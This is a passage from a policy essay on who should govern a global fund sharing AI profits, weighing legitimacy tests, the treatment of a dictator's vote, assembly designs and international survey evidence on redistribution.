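Their example of lost integrity is the United Nations' Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil in the 1990s and early 2000s to buy food and other essentials while it was under sanctions. Saddam Hussein's government sold $64.2 billion of oil, and more than half of the companies involved paid it illegal surcharges or kickbacks. The UN bodies in charge did not follow their own accountability procedures. The programme was meant to feed Iraqis without enriching Hussein, but while it helped feed them, it also enriched him. An AI fund that worked through the general could easily repeat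 this.

Buchanan and Keohane treat secrecy as evidence that something is wrong. An institution that withholds basic information deserves the same suspicion as a used car that the seller won't let a mechanic inspect. This test is useful because outsiders can apply it without knowing everything that goes on inside the institution.

Under this standard, the fund's legitimacy would not depend on the general's consent. He could have a seat as long as it did not damage the fund's work. Such damage occurred at the UN Commission on Human Rights, which Libya chaired in 2003 and which lost its reputation because governments like Libya's sat on it. The tests are a matter of degree, and a fund that failed one might still deserve support if recipients had no better source of money and its managers were able and willing to fix the problem.

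The weakness is that the standard relies on journalists, charities and researchers to do the checking, and in Karvia the general jails such people. Exiles and foreign reporters could do some of it, but the fund would be hardest to check where theft was most likely.

### A vote for everyone affected

*The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) starts from the intuition that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. The principle moves the vote from governments to individuals. It is hard to apply because who is affected depends on what gets decided, which in turn depends on who votes.

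Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, avoids the circularity by including everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. In practice, almost everyone in the world would vote on almost everything. He thinks including unaffected people does little harm, since they have no interests in the matter and their votes should be random. He accepts that a world democracy may be politically impossible, and perhaps even undesirable while people care so little about strangers.

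A fund that pays everyone does not need Goodin's sweeping version of the principle, because any change to the payment changes the income of every person alive. The principle would give the farmer a vote and would not let the general speak for her. The Norwegian government would have no vote of its own and could vote only as an agent that Norwegians had chosen.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that if people get the right to take part because they have interests at stake, those with more at stake could claim more votes than others. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, accept this and argue that a person's vote should weigh as much as the decision affects them. A payment of $50 adds 5% to an income of $1,000 and 0.1% to an income of $50,000. If votes were weighted by that percentage, the farmer's vote would count 50 times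 as much as a typical American's. Americans would answer that the levy that pays for the fund affects them too, and somebody would have to decide how to compare the two effects.

Goodin also discusses people who cannot vote, such as small children and people not yet born. Someone has to represent their interests, and a good guardian must know those interests and be willing to put them first. The general may know Karvia well, but he is unwilling to put the farmer's interests first. If the fund excludes him, it therefore has a duty to find her a better guardian or, preferably, to give her a vote of her own.

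### Who could speak for Karvians

The main possibilities differ in who would represent Karvians and in who would have to pass judgment on their government.

| Arrangement | Who would speak for Karvians | Who would make the key judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Admit "decent" non-liberal governments | The general, if he qualified; otherwise nobody | Other members, or a court they set up |
| Weight votes by a democracy score | The general, with fewer votes | The researchers who produce the score |
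| Directly elected assembly | Members whom Karvians elect | Observers who certify the election |
| Assembly chosen by lot | Karvians whose names come up | Nobody rates the government; the organisers run the draw |
| Expert trustees | People from any country who must act for everyone | Whoever appoints the trustees |

**Decent governments.** Rawls would welcome some undemocratic countries, which he called "decent", as equal members of international society. *Japan's China engagement conundrum* (The Japan Times, 2020) summarises his test as requiring their rulers to respect human rights, uphold the rule of law and govern in consultation with the country's communities. He imagined a country called Kazanistan, where only members of the majority religion can hold the highest offices, but minorities practise their own religions freely and officials must seriously answer objections. He argued that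 liberal and decent peoples would each choose the same principles for dealing with one another if their representatives did not know how large or powerful their own people were.

A government does not qualify just by treating its citizens well. Huseby explains that Rawls excludes "benevolent absolutisms", which respect human rights but give people no meaningful part in politics. Some governments that V-Dem classes as autocracies, perhaps Singapore's, might pass the test, but the general would fail.

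Neufeld (2013), in *Liberal Foreign Policy and the Ideal of Fair Social Cooperation*, objects to Rawls's generosity toward decent societies. Rawls calls the institutions of liberal societies fair and those of decent societies merely decent, and Neufeld argues that a hierarchical society can never be a fair system of cooperation among its members. The objection is strong if a seat is a mark of respect for the government, but weaker if it is a way to hear from the people, since officials in a place like Kazanistan would at least have to listen to them.

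A government can easily appear to pass this test, though. Saudi Arabia has had a Consultative Council since 1993, but the king appoints its members and it cannot pass laws. The general could quickly set up something similar. Other governments would then have to decide whether it was real, and they judge each other partly by friendship. The UN General Assembly has elected China, Cuba and Saudi Arabia to the Human Rights Council, which replaced a discredited commission in 2006. The Assembly does sometimes act, as when it suspended Russia from the council in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine.

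A narrower test would depend only on how a ruler took office. The African Union's founding treaty bars governments that come to power by unconstitutional means from taking part in the union, which suspended Gabon after a coup in 2023. This test is easier to apply than one based on decency, but it wouldn't exclude a president who rigs elections. Coup leaders could also regain acceptance through an election. In April 2025 the general who led Gabon's coup won a presidential election with about 95% of the vote, and the union lifted the suspension that month.

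**A democracy score.** V-Dem and others rate countries on a continuous scale, so a fund could set each country's votes by multiplying its population by a score from 0 to 1. If Karvia scored 0.1, the general would have 3 million votes. A democracy of 5 million that scored 0.8 would have 4 million. A score avoids the problem that a country near the cutoff for a list, such as India, gains or loses all its votes when researchers reclassify it. It also gives the general a reason to release some prisoners, since raising Karvia's score to 0.2 would double his votes.

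But Karvians gain none of the votes he loses. The remaining 3 million still reflect his will, and the other 27 million disappear. The original objection implies that he should have no votes, and the reply implies that Karvians should have 30 million, so the score is consistent with neither argument.

Governments would put heavy pressure on the researchers who produce the score. In 2021 the World Bank abandoned *Doing Business*, its ranking of how easy countries make it to run a company, after an outside investigation found that staff had changed China's data under pressure from the Bank's leaders. Kristalina Georgieva, the most senior official it criticised, rejected the finding. *Doing Business* brought countries only prestige and some influence with investors. A score that controlled votes over the fund's $400 billion a year would matter much more to governments, and if it depended on expert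 opinion, they could try to bribe or threaten many of the experts.

**An elected assembly.** Goodin mentions campaigners who want a directly elected second chamber of the United Nations, with seats in proportion to population. In an assembly of 1,000, each member would represent about 8 million people, and Karvia would have four seats. The European Parliament shows that voters in different countries can elect a common assembly, but every EU member state has to be a democracy, and even so only about half of eligible voters took part in the 2024 election.

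In Karvia, the general would decide who could stand for election and who counted the votes, and his four members would then claim to speak for the people. This is worse than giving him a seat under his own name. The fund could refuse to seat members unless observers certified the election, but then Karvians would be silenced again whenever he cheated. It could instead let exiles, who could speak freely, vote for those seats, although people who have left a country often want different things from people who stayed.

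**A lottery.** A citizens' assembly chosen by lot would not depend on an election that the general could rig. An assembly of 100 would usually have no Karvians, but one of 1,000 would include at least one about 98% of the time, and usually three or four. About 740 of the 1,000 would come from countries that V-Dem classifies as autocracies, but they would attend as individuals, and a Karvian teacher or a Chinese welder would have no reason to vote as their rulers wished unless someone forced them to.

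The general could still threaten the members' families. A secret ballot helps, because a member can promise to vote as he orders and then vote differently, and neither can prove how she voted. Speaking in debate would still be dangerous. He could also falsify the population data used for the draw. The deepest weakness of a lottery is that nobody chose the members or can dismiss them. The farmer gets an equal chance of a seat and some confidence that people like her will have one, but if the members ignore her, she can only wait for the next draw.

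**Trustees.** Expert trustees can act quickly and don't need the general's permission. Christiano gives experts a place in international law-making as long as they are bound to pursue aims set by representative states. For Karvians, the trustees would be guardians in Goodin's sense, so their knowledge and willingness matter more than their degrees. Whoever appoints them could choose people who already share the appointer's views. If the company that gave the money appoints them, they may be slow to sue it.

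After the Second World War, the UN placed 11 territories under the supervision of a Trusteeship Council, which accepted petitions from the inhabitants. One was Nauru, a Pacific island rich in phosphate, which Australia administered on behalf of itself, Britain and New Zealand. The trustees' farmers got cheap fertiliser, and mining ruined most of the island. Nauruans' petitions got a hearing, but they could do little about the mining until independence in 1968 gave them a government that could go to court. It sued Australia in 1989, and Australia settled four years later for A$107 million.

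This is a reason to give each beneficiary of a fund, from the start, the right to sue in a country with independent courts, or to let a charity sue for them. Trustees who could lose a lawsuit brought by Karvian exiles would have more reason to look after the farmer than trustees who only had to publish an annual report.

### Sharing money and controlling AI

A body that hands out money may not need as strong a right to decide as a body that controls the technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish everyone's claim to benefit from the technology from their right to a say in governing it. Buchanan and Keohane define legitimacy as a right to rule, and a fund that sends the farmer $50 without conditions hardly rules her, since her only obligation to it is not to claim twice.

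The people who pay are in a different position. A body that taxes them is ruling them and needs the right to do so. A legislature such as Congress already has that right over American companies, but a new world body would have to establish it. If a company gives the money voluntarily, nobody is compelled, so a private fund can start with a weaker claim to legitimacy than a treaty organisation. But a company that promises to benefit humanity and then chooses all the recipients itself could fail the test of integrity.

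Attaching conditions to payments turns them into something closer to rule. In Forethought's plan for a coalition of democracies, countries lose their share of the profits if they train a very large AI model without permission. That may be a sensible safety rule, but it imposes a penalty on people who had no vote on it. The same is true of a fund that pays only governments that adopt certain policies. If there are fewer conditions and the founding agreement fixes more of the terms, there is less to vote on, so it matters less who has a vote. The founders would still have made the original choices for everyone, so the agreement would need a way for others to reopen them.

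A board that controls advanced AI decides things that nobody can opt out of. If it deploys a dangerous system, Karvians bear the risk whether or not their country is a member. Leaving them without a voice is a much greater wrong here than in a decision about the size of a payment. But giving the general a vote is also much more dangerous, because he could use it on matters that affect Brazilians and Norwegians as well as Karvians. Neither giving him a seat nor leaving it empty is a good answer. An assembly elected or chosen by lot would matter most here, but governments and companies are least likely to accept one when they are deciding who controls the technology.

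Larger payments would also give whoever can stop them more control over the people who receive them. If the farmer lost $50, she might have a bad year. If the fund grew twentyfold, she would receive $1,000, as much as she earns now, and Karvians might stop growing food that they could buy more cheaply abroad. The people who could stop the payments would then have more power over her than many governments have over their citizens, and they would need a correspondingly strong right to use it.

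## What people in many countries say

A fund's right to make decisions for people does not depend only on whether they like it, but its founders could learn a lot by asking them. In 2026 the Windfall Trust, which wants to pay a dividend to everyone in the world, did so with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that consults the public about AI. The project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* presents the answers of 1,041 people in 64 countries. Academic researchers have asked much larger samples related questions, including many people living under non-democratic governments.

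### How the survey found its respondents

The survey was the eighth of the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues. In these online sessions, people answer questions, explain their reasons and vote on the reasons others give. Each session lasts 15 to 60 minutes (Collective Intelligence Project, *Global Dialogues*). Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in research, finds the participants. It sets a quota for each region in proportion to its population (Banks, 2025, *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*). In regions where participants are hard to find, places go to whoever signs up first from any country there, so one or two countries could fill most of a region's quota.

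The Project says this is not a representative poll. Two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, and they were more urban and more used to technology than the rest of the world. Nearly all (98%) came across AI at least once a week. About a quarter of the world's people are offline, so someone like the Karvian farmer had almost no chance of taking part.

Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, measured how closely the first seven rounds matched the world's population. About 40% of respondents would have had to come from other countries to match it by country alone. Analysts can correct for this by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups, but the results then depend heavily on a few individuals. After weighting by country, sex and age, an average round of 1,075 people was about as precise as a random sample of 189. If the eighth round was similar, a result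 near 50% could be off by about 7 points in either direction by chance alone. Weighting also cannot recover the views of people who never go online.

### What they wanted from a fund

| Question | Most popular answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Why share AI's benefits? | AI is built on shared human knowledge: 46% | Compensation for lost jobs: 32%. Payment for personal data used in training: 13% |
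| How should a global fund deliver its resources? | Cash sent straight to people: 67% | Government grants or better public services: 9% |
| What is the main worry about a fund? | Corruption in distribution: 49% | Government interference: 32% |
| Who should run it at the start? | A small expert team: 52% | |
| Who should run it at global scale? | A large representative council: 69% | |
| How should council members be chosen? | For their expertise: 48% | By election: 34%. By government appointment: 11% |

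The most popular reason for sharing AI wealth is the argument from shared knowledge, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend and Senator Sanders uses to support his bill. It ranked first in every income group, but compensation for lost jobs was ahead in Europe, by 41% to 39%, and well ahead in the Middle East and North Africa, at 50%.

The Project concludes that people see AI as a collective achievement that should bring collective returns. If everyone helped to build AI, equal payments would seem natural, but the respondents preferred to pay according to need. When money is short, 55% would give more to fewer people in genuine need, and 64% would serve the poorest regions first even if AI had not caused their poverty. These answers fit the argument from basic needs better than the idea of a collective achievement. They also fit the Windfall Trust's plan to start with the poorest communities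 better than Equal Right's plan to pay everyone, including the rich.

When asked to choose, 52% of respondents preferred a society that guarantees jobs, with shorter hours and better conditions, while 39% preferred one that guarantees an income. Many of those who chose jobs said that work gives people purpose and company, which a monthly payment would not replace.

### Free services or cash

Two results seem to contradict each other. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% of people chose free public services such as health care, education, transport and housing. Cash came last, at 10%. Yet 67% wanted a global fund to send people cash. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24% must have both chosen services and supported the fund, because 57% and 67% add up to 124%.

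The Project suspects that people want public services but do not trust public institutions to provide them. Of the respondents, 56% distrusted their government to do what is right, and 27% trusted it. Someone might like the idea of a free clinic but doubt that the health ministry would spend the money on it.

This explanation is plausible, and the worry about corruption supports it. If it is right, people who trust their government should be less likely to switch to cash, but the Project's article does not test this. The two questions also differ in that the first is about what a community needs and the second is about what a distant fund should do. A Dane who trusts her government might want free hospitals from Copenhagen and still think that a world fund should send cash, since it would be bad at running hospitals.

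Either explanation supports paying people directly, though a ruler like Karvia's general could still obstruct the payments.

People in rich countries, who would pay for much of any global scheme, seem less concerned about whether the money goes to governments or directly to people. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) reports a survey of 14,150 people in 18 countries from January and February. In the nine rich democracies it covered, 73.5% supported rich countries giving 0.5% of their GDP, roughly $350 billion a year, to governments in poor countries. Support was almost the same for giving the money directly to people. The Global Dialogue may have found a much stronger preference because it made people choose between routes.

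### Experts, elections and governments

Only 11% of the Global Dialogue's respondents would let governments appoint the council's members. The Project did not report a question about whether dictatorships should have votes, but rejecting government appointment would prevent both dictatorships and democratic governments from choosing members. Respondents who reject it may care less about which governments deserve seats than about whether any government does.

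It is harder to say what they would want instead of governments. Expertise and election are not really alternatives, because people could elect someone for their expertise. Somebody would also have to decide who counts as an expert, and an AI company would probably choose different people than the UN would. A "representative" council could represent countries equally, people equally, or different ages and incomes, and the 69% who wanted one may disagree about which.

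The 52% preference for starting with a small expert team is weak, since the true figure could easily be below half given sampling error. Starting with experts also carries a risk, because the first managers would write rules that could be as hard to change as the IMF's voting shares. The fund could reduce this risk by specifying in its founding agreement when the council takes over.

### Answers from democracies and dictatorships

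The Project breaks its results down by region, not by form of government, but the regional results show little sign of a divide between democracies and autocracies. Compensation for lost jobs was the leading reason for sharing AI wealth both in Europe, which is mostly democratic, and in the Middle East and North Africa, where V-Dem classes nearly every country as an autocracy.

*Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) analyses answers from 40,680 people in 20 countries, collected in 2021 and 2022. One question proposed a world assembly to draft climate treaties, "with every adult in the world having one vote to elect the members", in CNRS News's wording. A majority supported it in every country except the United States, where 48% did. Those countries include China, India, Turkey and Ukraine, all of which V-Dem now classes as autocracies.

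Global Government Forum's *Majority of citizens support development of global climate policy, study finds* reports that 53% of Americans and 86% of Chinese respondents supported a tax on millionaires everywhere to help finance low-income countries. The gap probably has more to do with income than with dictatorship. Support averaged 78% in the middle-income countries, which stood to gain more or lose less, and 64% in the high-income ones. People in China may also have been careful about what they told a survey company, though a question about foreign millionaires is less dangerous to answer than one about their own government.

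In *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera studied voting rules more closely. In 2019 they surveyed 7,610 people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States, using online panels that matched each country's population by age, sex and region. Each person chose between imaginary versions of the United Nations that differed on nine features, such as how countries appoint delegates and which members have a veto. Because the features varied at random, the researchers could work out how much each affected people's choices.

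Respondents liked the UN least when only governments sat in its highest body. They preferred adding a second chamber of national parliamentarians, and liked a chamber of directly elected members even more. In all six countries, the least popular option was to make decisions binding only on states that voluntarily accept them. International law and Christiano's theory both give great weight to the consent of states, so their defenders would have to explain why the public is wrong about this.

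People also favoured their own countries' interests. Chinese, Russian and American respondents tended to support keeping their governments' vetoes, while Argentinians, Indians and Spaniards did not. One of the nine features was special rights for democratic countries, the closest any survey question here comes to the dispute over the general's vote. Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, a summary by the three researchers, gives no result for that feature and no effect sizes for the others.

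A later study asked people in 17 countries about a democratic world government that would deal only with global issues. Support averaged 75% in countries that Freedom House, an American organisation, rates as partly free or not free, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *New Oxford/Dublin research*. Support was lower in free countries, and the researchers suggest that people there may fear losing democratic privileges. A majority supported the idea in every country surveyed except the United States, where Ghassim puts the figure at 45%.

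This counts against Forethought's worry that a world electorate would be more likely to choose authoritarian rule, but doesn't refute it. Some supporters of a democratic world government may also approve of a strong leader, as many supporters of democracy did in the Pew survey that Forethought relies on.

People can also support a more democratic system without being angry about the present one. *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit*, which draws on experiments with about 42,000 people in 17 countries, finds that most do not see global governance as highly undemocratic. A fund with an unelected board might therefore meet little public resistance, even if it had no right to decide.

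### A popular rule with an unpopular result

In 2023 Fabre and colleagues ran a second set of surveys, with 5,000 people in the United States and 3,000 across France, Germany, Spain and Britain. They asked whether to "democratize" bodies such as the UN and the IMF by making each country's votes proportional to its population. Among people with an opinion, 58% of Americans and 71% of Europeans were in favour.

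At the IMF, that rule would cut the American share of the votes by about three-quarters and give non-democratic states a large majority. The question omitted both effects and used the word "democratize", which makes the rule sound attractive. Many who agreed probably wanted people to count equally and did not consider that, in much of the world, a ruler would cast the people's votes. The world assembly in the earlier survey handles this problem better because individuals would elect its members, though only where elections are honest.

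### Whether rich countries would pay

The main policy in the 2023 surveys resembles a global dividend. Companies would buy permits to emit carbon dioxide, and the money would be split equally among all adults in the world. The researchers told respondents that a typical person in their country would lose money, but 54% of Americans and 76% of Europeans still supported the policy. The researchers then tested whether this support was sincere.

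| Test | Effect on support for the scheme |
|---|---|
| Measure support without asking each person directly | 62% instead of 65%, a difference that could be chance |
| Ask people to endorse a petition, with the result going to the head of state's office | No significant change in the United States; 7 points lower in Europe |
| Show Americans six arguments against and three in favour | 11 points lower |
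| Add the scheme to a progressive candidate's platform | About 11 points more votes in France; no significant change elsewhere |

The first test hides each person's answer in a total. Some people saw a list of policies that included the scheme, and others saw the same list without it. Everyone reported only how many of the policies they supported, so nobody had to admit to opposing help for the poor. The average was 0.62 higher when the list included the scheme, so about 62% must have supported it. Researchers have used the same method to measure hidden opposition in Russia to the war in Ukraine, but Fabre and colleagues used it only in the five Western countries, so it cannot confirm the answers from China.

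In another experiment, people chose between pairs of political platforms with policies drawn at random. In Britain, France and Germany, a platform was 9 to 13 points more likely to win if it included the carbon scheme rather than no foreign policy. The effect was smaller and not statistically significant in Spain and among Americans who were not Republicans. The most popular policies, which improved public services such as health care and housing, added 15 to 18 points in most of the countries.

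The 11-point drop after people saw the arguments is the most useful warning for a global AI fund, because a real campaign would include well-funded opponents. Support also depends heavily on wording. In the earlier 20-country survey, only 34% of people in high-income countries, or about half of those with an opinion, supported a carbon tax to fund a worldwide basic income.

Voters in the five countries also attach conditions to sending money abroad. While 62% wanted their country to give more foreign aid, only 17% wanted this unconditionally. Of the other 45%, about three-quarters wanted to be sure that the money reached people in need, and two-thirds wanted recipient countries to respect climate targets and human rights. A payment to Karvia's treasury would probably fail both conditions. A payment to the farmer's phone might meet the first but fail the second, and the farmer would then lose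 her money because of the general's conduct.

### The American poll on AI shares

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) is the best evidence on US public opinion about an AI fund. Verasight polled 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, as Sanders was introducing his bill. It recruited them by post, text message and online advertising, and weighted the results to match the adult population. Half read that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock "to a fund owned by the American public", and the other half read the same question with Sanders's name in it.

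| Version | People | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A Senator" | 849 | 21% | 48% | 69% |
| "Senator Bernie Sanders" | 841 | 24% | 40% | 64% |

Each half has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the gap between the versions could be due to chance. Some press reports, including *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026), gave the 69% as the view of all 1,690 people, but only half of them saw that version. Support for the unnamed senator's proposal was about 81% among people under 30 and 62% among those over 65.

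The question was also easy to agree with. It did not mention pension funds, the effect on investment or who would control the fund, and it had no "I don't know" option. Another question in the same poll, about who should judge whether an AI model is safe, did have such an option, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Most supporters of the stock transfer chose "somewhat", and a campaign against the bill would target them.

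The poll shows that taking half of the companies' shares sounds acceptable to most Americans. It gives very little evidence about their views on sharing the money abroad, because the question described a fund for Americans. Someone who agreed might have liked a world fund even more, or might have agreed only because foreigners would get nothing.

Fabre and colleagues' results suggest that both kinds of people exist, and the first may be more common than politicians assume. Among Americans with an opinion, 73% supported a national tax on millionaires to pay for public services, and 69% supported a worldwide one to help low-income countries. When asked how much of the revenue from a global wealth tax should go to low-income countries, at least 88% of people in every country chose more than zero, and the average was a third. If Americans treated the Sanders fund the same way, about $117 billion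 of its $350 billion a year would go abroad, or nearly $150 for each of the poorest 800 million people. An American's payment would fall from about $1,000 to a little under $700.

The wealth tax would fall only on fortunes above $5 million, so almost none of the respondents would pay it. A lottery in the same surveys came closer to testing what people would give up themselves. Respondents had a chance to win $100 and decided in advance how much of it to give to a poor person, who was either African or from their own country. Europeans gave about the same to both. Americans gave 3 points less to Africans, and Trump voters and people who had not voted accounted for the whole difference. But giving away part of a prize they probably wouldn't win is much easier than accepting a smaller cheque every year.
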